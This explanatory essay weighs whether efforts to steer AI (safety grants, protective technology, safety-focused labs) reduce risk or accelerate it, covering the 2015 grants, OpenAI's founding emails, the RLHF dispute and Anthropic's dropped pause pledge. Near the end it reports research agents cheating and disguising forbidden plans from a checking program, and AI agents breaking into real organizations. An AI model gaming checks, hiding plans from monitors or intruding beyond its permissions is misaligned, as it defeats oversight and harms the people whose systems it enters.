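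Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and the defense against it in 15, and that each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe during the five-year gap is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If funders bring the defense forward by three years, the gap shrinks to two years and the chance falls to about 4%. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years has the same effect, so making people safer doesn't require stopping it permanently.

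Bostrom therefore proposed both delaying dangerous technology and advancing protective technology. EA Forum's *Differential progress* notes that he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, which is why it appeals to people who oppose a halt. But someone who funds protective work and does nothing to delay the danger is following only half of his proposal.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. In 2002 Bostrom himself put superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could give policy advice and speed up defenses against nanotechnology. He acknowledged that it had its own dangers, but thought people would have to face them eventually. Nielsen points out that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people today would see building it as protective.

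Nielsen gives other examples. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be readier to strike first. Bostrom listed surveillance as a way to reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Even vaccines can help an attacker who immunizes only his own side. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, so the idea can still be useful, but his examples mean that a funder should get independent opinions about a project and reassess it later.

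Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as locks are worth having on a house even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen gives the example of nuclear power, where opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some types of technology without any law against them. Controlling equipment can also slow the spread of a technology. The Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up.

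Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a defensive version in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where "d" can stand for "defensive" or "decentralized" and "acc" for "acceleration". He favored protections such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and wanted them to work without concentrating power in a government or company. That requirement would rule out much of the surveillance on Bostrom's list. Such protections would help against people who use AI to make a virus or break into computers, but they may do less against an AI system that is better than the defenders at finding weaknesses.

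### The grants of 2015

*Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which he wrote that "turning funding spigots on or off" could change when a technology appeared, who developed it and in what context. Within a year of the book's publication, a donor was testing this idea on AI.

In January 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. AI researchers had just signed an open letter calling for such work, months before the institute's letter on autonomous weapons. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), Musk said he was giving the money because leading researchers considered AI safety important and he agreed. That reason doesn't depend on AI being inevitable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he loved technology "because it's what's made 2015 better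 than the stone age", and described the aim as getting the benefits while avoiding the pitfalls.

Musk's gift was large for such a small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview for donors, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so Musk had given about five times what the two together spent in a year. GiveWell argued for funding on the grounds that the risks were plausible though very uncertain, the stakes were enormous, and few philanthropists were paying attention.

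It also reproduces the topics on which the Future of Life Institute invited proposals. The computer science topics included proving that a system has certain properties, preventing unwanted behavior in a system that meets its specification, protecting systems from tampering, and keeping them under human control once they are running. The institute also wanted work on law, ethics, jobs and public policy. One question was whether governments should ban some categories of autonomous weapons.

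Crowe (2015), in *Elon Musk Donates Millions to Protect Humans from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, to be spent over three years. The grants paid for research on AI's effects on society as well as on how to control it. A Duke University project received $200,000 to study ethics and AI, and one at Rice University received $69,000 to study how AI would affect work. Musk also called for national or international regulation.

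A third grant went to Heather Roff, a political scientist at the University of Denver, and a British nonprofit she was working with. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* says they received $104,000 for a year's research on autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted to ban weapons beyond "meaningful human control", but nobody had established what the phrase meant. Roff was building a database of existing semi-autonomous weapons, starting with those of the five countries that export and import the most arms. She wanted to know, for example, how a naval gun that fires at incoming missiles differs in autonomy from a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

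Her project could help people who wanted to make the weapons safer and also those who wanted a ban, since a treaty needs definitions. The institute published its weapons letter the same month, so it evidently saw no need to choose between funding research and campaigning for a ban.

The Popular Science article also shows how easily people call opposite outcomes inevitable. Its author had once thought campaigners for a ban were wasting their time. After seeing how many AI researchers had signed the weapons letter, he called autonomous weapons "a doomed technology", but eleven years later there is still no ban.

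Some researchers thought it was too soon to spend money on controlling advanced AI. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute, describes a debate at a conference that December. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about travel to the star system Alpha Centauri. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, replied that it was better to prepare in advance than to start when people already needed answers. Legg's argument looks stronger now, since AI has advanced much faster than Ng's comparison suggested. Even Ng said he was glad that others were studying the ethics of AI, though he did not want to do it himself.

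### Altman's email and the case for OpenAI

Conn's review also counted the launch of OpenAI in December 2015, with $1 billion in announced funding, as good news for AI safety research. But OpenAI was going to build advanced AI, not just study how to make it safe, and its announced funding was more than 140 times the July grants combined.

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, had suggested the project to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman began by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." In that case, he wrote, it would be better if Google were not the first to build it. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the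 world and the researchers would be paid like startup employees if it worked. He promised to support all regulation. Musk answered that it was "probably worth a conversation."

Altman's email gives no reasons for thinking that AI is unstoppable or that Google would be a bad choice. A month later, he added that the AI should serve "individual empowerment", and that this distributed future seemed safest to him. In September 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." They and Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one. They also warned that the company structure under discussion could let Musk become a dictator.

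These emails, also in Internal Tech Emails, show that the founders feared both AI that escaped control and AI that obeyed the wrong person. Safety research does little about the second danger, and might make it worse by helping the owner control the system. That gives the founders a reason to build the technology themselves, but only if they are more trustworthy than their competitors.

As a safeguard, Altman proposed in November 2015 that OpenAI's bylaws require board consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. Researchers' contracts would also mention the rule. But the proposal restricts only release, so a company could still build a dangerous system, use it internally and lose control of it.

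The plan also required OpenAI to stay ahead. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that the company needed the best AI results every year, and that it should expand its cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware might eventually cost up to $10 billion. He wrote that with enough money, they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born." A company that wants to build powerful AI before anyone else has to keep up with the richest companies in the world, whereas a charity that funds safety research can do useful work with $69,000.

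OpenAI published these emails to defend itself against Musk, so it had reason to choose emails that helped its case. They are good evidence of what the founders told one another, but not a complete record of their motives.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes a version of this argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company acknowledges that it is building what it believes could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls this a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with developers who care less about safety.

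This is a better argument than wanting somebody other than Google to be first, because it gives a reason to prefer one builder to another. But its strength depends on how much more careful that builder is. Founders are poor judges of their own caution, so every company that joined the race could honestly believe it was more careful than the others.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier supported a less ambitious form of steering. In 2015 he was a scientific adviser on the overview that GiveWell published. According to the overview, he and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt recommended research on how AI could learn values, so that programmers would not have to write them in. A donor could have paid for that research without starting an AI company.

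### Three ways to steer, and what each assumes

People who say they want to "make AI beneficial" may mean any of the following:

| Form of steering | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for safety research | The 2015 grants | The research produces something useful, and developers use it |
| Build protective technology | Drexler's shields, Buterin's defenses | People can tell defense from offense, and the defense arrives in time |
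| Build the dangerous technology first, more carefully | OpenAI's founding plan, Anthropic | Others would build it anyway, the newcomer stays more careful, and its entry does not speed up the rest too much |

The case for safety research does not depend on believing that killer robots are inevitable. The research may make AI safer if a halt fails, and a halt that lasts 20 years would give researchers 20 more years to learn how to control AI. Some safety research can speed up AI development, though, because a more reliable system is also a more useful product. Protective technology such as vaccines would be worth having even if nobody ever built powerful AI.

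Only the third form depends on inevitability, at least in the weaker sense that somebody will build the technology if this company abstains. Otherwise the company might create the danger it set out to reduce. Even if somebody else would build it, the company's entry can make a good outcome less likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that powerful AI has a 50% chance of turning out well if one of the existing companies builds it. A more careful newcomer has a 25% chance of building it first, and if it does, the chance of a good outcome is 60%. Its entry raises the overall chance to 52.5%. But if the added competition makes every company hurry, lowering each one's chance of a good outcome by three percentage points, the overall chance falls to 49.5%, slightly worse than if the newcomer had stayed out.

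This calculation leaves out ways the newcomer could help without winning, such as publishing safety methods that others adopt or showing governments which rules are practical. Those benefits could outweigh the extra haste, but a founder who relies on them needs a reason to think that competitors will follow. Someone unconvinced by the case for OpenAI or Anthropic can still support the 2015 grants.

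### The choice in numbers

Supporters of steering often argue that a halt is so unlikely that nobody should spend money on it. A simple model shows why this does not follow. Let *h* be the chance of a halt, *g* the chance of a good outcome if somebody builds powerful AI, and *v* the value of a halt, on a scale from 0 for a catastrophe to 1 for a good outcome with AI. The expected value of the future is then:

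*hv* + (1 − *h*)*g*

Suppose that *h* = 0.02, *g* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.8. These are illustrative numbers, not estimates. The 0.8 means that a world without powerful AI would miss some benefits, such as new medicines, but would be much better than a catastrophe. The expected value is 0.016 + 0.49, or 0.506. Different efforts would change it as follows:

| Result of the effort | Expected value | Change |
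|---|---|---|
| *g* rises by 0.005 | 0.5109 | +0.0049 |
| *h* rises by 0.005 | 0.5075 | +0.0015 |
| *h* rises by 0.02 | 0.5120 | +0.0060 |
| *h* rises by 0.005 and *g* by 0.004 | 0.5114 | +0.0054 |
| *h* rises by 0.005 and *g* falls by 0.003 | 0.5046 | −0.0014 |

Raising *g*, the chance of a good outcome without a halt, is worth 1 − *h*, or 0.98, per unit, because the improvement matters whenever there is no halt. Raising *h*, the chance of a halt, is worth only *v* − *g*, or 0.3, per unit, because AI might have gone well without one. With these numbers, a campaign for a halt has to raise *h* a little over three times as much as safety research raises *g* to do as much good.

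The small size of *h* hardly matters. If *h* were 0.2 instead of 0.02, raising *g* by 0.005 would add 0.0040 instead of 0.0049, and raising *h* by 0.005 would still add 0.0015. How far an effort can move each chance matters much more. Drexler's claim that suppression is futile would settle the question, because it means that no effort can raise *h*. The claim that a halt is unlikely is much weaker, because it leaves open whether an effort could raise *h*.

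The comparison also depends on how dangerous people think AI is. Someone who puts *g* at 0.2 should value a higher chance of a halt twice as much, at 0.6 per unit. Someone who puts *g* at 0.9 should oppose even an easy halt, because *v* is only 0.8. Kurzweil and Joy could both use this formula and still disagree, since Kurzweil would probably set *v* lower to account for the people new technology might cure.

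In the last two rows of the table, a campaign for a halt also affects *g*. A failed campaign might still frighten governments into adopting useful safety rules, and could then do more good than safety research that raised *g* by 0.005. Or the campaign might set worried researchers against activists, as Drexler feared, which could cancel out its benefits. Safety research can also affect both chances. An experiment that shows a system deceiving its makers may help them learn how to fix the problem, and may also persuade a government that a halt is necessary.

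Nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in any of these chances, so donors cannot use the formula to decide where to give. It does show that the better strategy depends on who is choosing. A programmer can do almost nothing to bring about a worldwide halt but might contribute something to safety research. The president of the United States could change the chance of a halt far more by offering China a treaty. Steering could therefore be right for the programmer but not for the president, even if they agree about every number in the formula.

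### Can people do both?

Critics of the choice between halting and steering AI say people can do both. The texts that argue for steering support this view. Drexler wanted selective delay, Kurzweil wanted to give up some designs, Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies, and Nielsen would include bans. They disagreed with Joy mainly about how much to stop. The two approaches can also help each other, because a delay gives safety researchers more time, and their findings can help regulators decide what to restrict.

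Money spent on beneficial AI can't also be spent on trying to halt AI. But the first million dollars given to a neglected cause usually achieves more than the hundredth, so a donor who thinks both approaches have some chance would often do best to split the money. The two approaches also don't always need the same people. A mathematician who studies how to control AI would not necessarily make a good treaty negotiator.

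Steering AI and trying to halt it are hardest to combine for a company that builds powerful AI in order to influence it. If the company slows down alone, it may fall behind and lose that influence. It can ask governments to slow every company at once without contradicting its strategy, and Altman's promise to support all regulation would commit him to accepting such a rule. But its investors expect growth and its employees may own shares, so it has strong reasons to decide that it is too early for a halt. A researcher with a grant from the Future of Life Institute has much less to lose if a halt succeeds.

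## Has the strategy made AI safer, or sped it up?

The steering strategy now has more than ten years of results. Its supporters can point to research that fixes some known faults of AI systems, at least in tests. Critics reply that some of the same people founded AI companies, helped turn language models into products and made risky systems easier to release, and that powerful AI may be arriving sooner as a result.

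### What the first grants bought

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the 2015 grants a year and a half into the research. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had contributed $1,186,000 to the program. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the 37 projects, and 87 workshops that the researchers had organized or attended. These figures show that the researchers were busy, but not whether their work made any AI system safer.

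The reviewers thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others probably would not have happened without the program, and looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Eight grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and these recipients might well have done similar work anyway. The reviewers doubted that Open Philanthropy would have wanted to fund the six projects on policy and strategy. They had also become more worried about researchers who present their existing work as safety research to get a grant.

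The reviewers were not independent, since one of them had helped run the program. They also had little confidence in their ratings because they had not studied the projects in depth. They believed the program had also made AI safety more respectable among researchers in neighboring fields. That may have mattered more than any of the papers, but they could not tell how large the effect was.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), because it thought MIRI's mathematical research had made limited progress and had less potential to reduce the risk than other work it could support. Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about the research's potential.

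### Safety money and the money behind AI

Funding has grown since then. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the grantmaker committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training for new researchers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million it committed in August. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

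The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the main grantmakers. Its figures are often best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
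| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Others | about $30 million | about $50 million |

The 2026 column adds up to roughly $1.8 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the same year, according to a count reported by Tom's Hardware. The grantmakers therefore expected to give about 25 cents for every $100 the four companies planned to spend on buildings and equipment. The list leaves out government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and AI companies' own safety teams. Even if those spent three times as much as all the grantmakers, the combined total would be about 1% of the four companies' planned capital spending.

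The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because data centers also run ordinary cloud services and a good safety idea may need very little equipment. Safety research is also short of people more than money. Coefficient Giving reports that it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its grantmaking. But the comparison does show that safety donors cannot outspend the companies, so to influence AI they have to find results that the companies will use.

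### A promising result in a bad summer

One such result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do safety research themselves. Two of the three worked at the AI company Anthropic or in its fellowship program. The team chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, such as deceiving users, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

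For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small AI model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used the scores to try again, for up to 48 hours. To guard against false success, the researchers hid one test from the agents, rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behavior.

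For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

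The contest favored the agents. Only they could learn from their failures, and luck inflated their score because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that the agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not that they are better researchers.

The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that checked its proposals. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught, and Chen and colleagues warn that future agents may try harder to hide it.

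There were also failures outside the laboratory that summer. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. Both companies employ many safety researchers, but their work did not prevent these break-ins.

These incidents are compatible with the August study, which tested something easier. Its small models answered questions or held conversations of a few turns, whereas the systems that broke into other organizations were agents carrying out long tasks. Chen and colleagues say that harder faults may appear only when agents work for days, which makes them slow and expensive to study. They fear that safety research will therefore improve more slowly than capability. Steering has to keep pace with capability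 to succeed, and fixing known faults in small models is only a start.

Safety funding did help people understand one of the incidents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, took part in an independent investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Outside experts who can examine an accident are a useful result of the strategy that doesn't appear in lists of papers and test scores. Nobody knows how the same systems would have behaved without ten years of safety research, so neither the tests nor the accidents settle whether AI is safer overall.

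### Did the founders add to the race?

Critics say safety-minded people sped up AI partly by founding companies. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Seven of OpenAI's leaders later left to form Anthropic, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023. One attempt to make the race safer thus led to three competing companies, although some of these people might have started AI companies anyway.

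In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra competitors usually raise the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes into speed. But OpenAI attracted new money to AI, so its founding may have enlarged the pool as well as dividing it.

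The founders reply that a careful competitor differs from just another competitor. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) partly supports them. It analyzes what happens when an outsider, such as a government or donor, makes computing power cheaper for one developer. Helping a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often makes the outcome safer, but helping one that cares only somewhat more can often be harmful, because the rivals respond to the stronger competition. Starting a company is not the same as subsidizing one, but the founders' case has the same weakness, since being a little more careful than Google isn't enough.

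It also matters whether careful people stay careful under pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players could advance safely or unsafely, with three levels of maximum private risk. Players' unsafe choices depended more on how the race was going than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. If companies behave like this, a founder's good intentions will matter less than whether the company is behind. But a game has much lower stakes than running a company, and it has no customers, regulators or safety staff.

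A competitor that falls behind does not necessarily become reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, that state holds off using the technology unless it catches up. The danger of adding a competitor therefore depends partly on how hostile the competitors are and how close the race is.

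### The dispute over human feedback

Another charge concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare an AI system's answers and developers train the system to give the kind people prefer. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he explains that most machine learning researchers then thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments. More ambitious safety methods also depend on such judgments, so he wanted to show that the basic version worked.

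OpenAI later used RLHF to make ChatGPT, a huge commercial success. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the technique had done far more damage. He credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect similar to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI.

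Their disagreement narrowed once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion increased it by 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at powerful AI and that more competitors would make the race worse. Both men were guessing, though they knew the field well.

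They still disagreed about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought developers could have got a very similar effect by training ChatGPT on examples of good conversations, and that the public would soon have discovered how capable language models were anyway. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which abused its users in early 2023. He believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he took its behavior as evidence that the alternatives did not yet produce a usable product.

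Christiano also argued that bringing forward the public's discovery of AI by a week did little harm, because so few people were working on safety in 2018 that losing a week then meant losing little research. This argument holds if the discovery also brought safety researchers into the field a week earlier. If it sped up the companies but not the safety researchers, the lost week comes just before powerful AI arrives, when many more people are working on safety and each week matters more.

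He thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train language models at all, not that they developed RLHF. He also rejects the assumption that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on safety, and wants researchers to explain which important failure their work addresses.

### When does refusing make a difference?

Christiano's defense depends partly on his view that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. Habryka objected that people who worked on RLHF had also told him the work might not happen without them. If others would have developed the technique just as soon, the researchers deserve neither blame for speeding up AI nor credit for the technique's safety benefits.

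The two views are compatible, because companies can be willing to pay for only part of a technique. A company would have had good reason to make chatbots polite and useful, but much less reason to study how the same training might fail on systems smarter than the people judging them. A researcher who does both kinds of work is therefore much easier to replace in the first than in the second. On this argument, safety researchers should leave the commercial part to others, which is close to Christiano's own second thoughts. He concluded that much of the follow-up research had needed larger models than he expected, so safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to smaller models.

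How much refusal delays a project depends on how many people refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 100 engineers for 24 months, or 2,400 engineer-months of work. If one engineer quits and the company takes three months to hire somebody equally good, the project loses three engineer-months, which a team of 100 makes up in about a day. If 30 engineers quit at the start and the company can't replace them, the remaining 70 need about 34 months, ten more than planned. One engineer can therefore be right that her own refusal hardly matters, but all 30 would be wrong to conclude the same about refusing together.

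In real projects, one person may have an idea that nobody else would have had for years, while a hundred others do work that any competent engineer could do. When the skill is common, the method is public and a customer is waiting, refusal is most likely to change only who does the work. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, which Palantir then took over, fits this description. Refusal is more likely to delay the work when the skill is scarce, or when the people who have it refuse together.

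Refusal can also change how carefully the work gets done, which is the companies' main reason for not refusing. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones will lead. The race experiment is a problem for this argument, because it suggests that caution depends largely on a competitor's position in the race. If so, a careful researcher who joins or leaves a company under pressure affects its caution less than she thinks. She may still influence details that a simple game leaves out, such as which tests the company runs before a release.

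### Why safer systems may not mean less risk

Even successful safety research may not reduce the danger. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, an effect economists call *risk compensation*. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF may have had a similar effect, since companies may be comfortable releasing more capable systems if they are more reliable.

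The essay shows how this could happen with only one company. Let *S* be the amount of safety research and *C* the capability of the AI the company releases. In a simple version of the model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−*C*/*S*), which is 100% when *C* is zero and falls as *C* rises, but more slowly when *S* is large. Avoiding catastrophe is worth *C* + *k* to the company, where *k* is the value of a world without the AI, and a catastrophe is worth 0.

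The company adds capability until the added risk offsets the added benefit, which happens at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, the company releases nothing. The table shows its choices when *k* is 0.5. In the last two columns, capability above 1 is useless or unattainable.

| Safety research (*S*) | Capability, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability, limit of 1 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
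|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 51% | 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 47% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 42% | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 39% | 1 | 90% |

More safety research makes catastrophe more likely if there is no limit, because the company uses every improvement to release something more capable. With a limit, research raises the risk at first and then lowers it, as happened in aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be few crashes. Crashes increased once planes were safe enough for people to use. Further research then cut the number of crashes per flight, since airlines gained little from flying more recklessly.

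In this model, better safety research always leaves the company better off by its own standards, even if the risk goes up, because the company gets more capability in return. People outside the company share the risk but may get much less of the benefit.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) added competition. Each company in the model can gain safety only by giving up some performance, and vice versa. After a breakthrough in safety research, a company can become safer without losing performance, or it can stay as safe as before and raise its performance to beat its rivals. If they all choose performance, competition can wipe out the whole benefit of the breakthrough, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

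Companies can't convert extra safety into extra performance when they are already at a "performance boundary", where any further performance would be prohibitively expensive, so safety research reduces the risk. This research may therefore help most when companies are careless, because they are already getting all the performance they can. More careful companies have been holding some performance back, and a small safety improvement may lead them to stop, so only large improvements are sure to help. Modeling Cooperation thinks a safety breakthrough is very unlikely to leave the world in more danger, since that requires quite restrictive assumptions in the model.

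The case that applies probably varies among AI companies. A company that wants a more capable AI but lacks the chips to train it is at the boundary, at least until the chips arrive. A company that has paused training until it has better safeguards, as some did in 2026, is holding back performance for safety. Better safeguards will let it resume training, and the risk may then be lower or higher than before. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research pushes the boundary outward, as RLHF arguably did by making language models more useful.

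Safer technology can also keep a race going. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modeled two companies facing a shared risk of disaster. In their model, the companies may race forever if the risk is low, but cannot if it is high. Safety research that lowered the risk from high to moderate might therefore remove a reason to slow down.

Christiano replies to this kind of objection that research on human feedback will keep making AI more useful, but he still tentatively thinks the benefits outweigh the harms. Modeling Cooperation doesn't recommend giving up safety research either. It concludes that research alone may not be enough, and that people should also think about how to govern its use. If rules limited capability, every safety improvement would reduce the risk. If they limited risk instead, companies could use each improvement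 to build more capable AI, up to the limit. That would be acceptable if regulators set the limit low enough and could measure the risk, but nobody yet measures it well for powerful AI.

### What happened to the promises

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, divided AI systems into levels of capability and listed the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

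Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead relies on a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, provides for outside review, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

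In a passage quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed politics, saying that policymakers had come to favor competitiveness and growth over safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. They were describing powerful AI as inevitable for any company acting alone, but their appeal for regulators' help suggests that companies could slow down together.

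Anthropic's reasoning is consistent with its case for building AI at all. But competition was also the reason for wanting a pledge, because a company with no rivals would feel little temptation to skip precautions. Outsiders now find it harder to tell whether a company is continuing for the sake of safety or just to keep up. By late May, Anthropic had revised the new policy three more times, which it was free to do because the policy is voluntary. Anthropic could still pause some work without the pledge, and it suspended some risky training later in the year.

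The earlier versions may still have helped. GovAI says company safety frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the strongest evidence for the companies' claim that developers can show governments which rules are practical. The laws also remain in force whatever Anthropic does with its own policy.

OpenAI has also moved away from its original plan. In 2025 it turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still owns a large stake. Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of betraying the charity he had helped fund. According to The Free Press Journal, he asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring.

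In May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limit was three years for his claim about the charity and two for his claim that the founders had enriched themselves. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the case, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor." Musk's ownership of xAI does give him a motive to hurt OpenAI, but that has no bearing on whether the founders kept their word.

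### Who decides what counts as beneficial?

The case also drew attention to how few people steer AI. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the future of AI depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures" and their rivalries. Altman originally planned for an even smaller group. In a June 2015 email to Musk, he proposed that five people decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever the answer wasn't obvious. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

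Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are now Coefficient Giving's main funders. The organization directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes that just over $200 million of this came from donors other than the couple's foundation. According to the funder bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving will supply more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026. To move faster, it now requires only one person besides the lead investigator to approve a typical grant. Twelve days after a first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety.

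Critics can object to the donors' influence even if every grant is sensible. People disagree about whether a good future with AI means faster medical research, protected jobs, less surveillance or no powerful AI at all, and the public has no vote on which of these the donors support. Researchers who depend on one funder may also hesitate to study questions the funder considers unimportant, or to say its strategy is mistaken.

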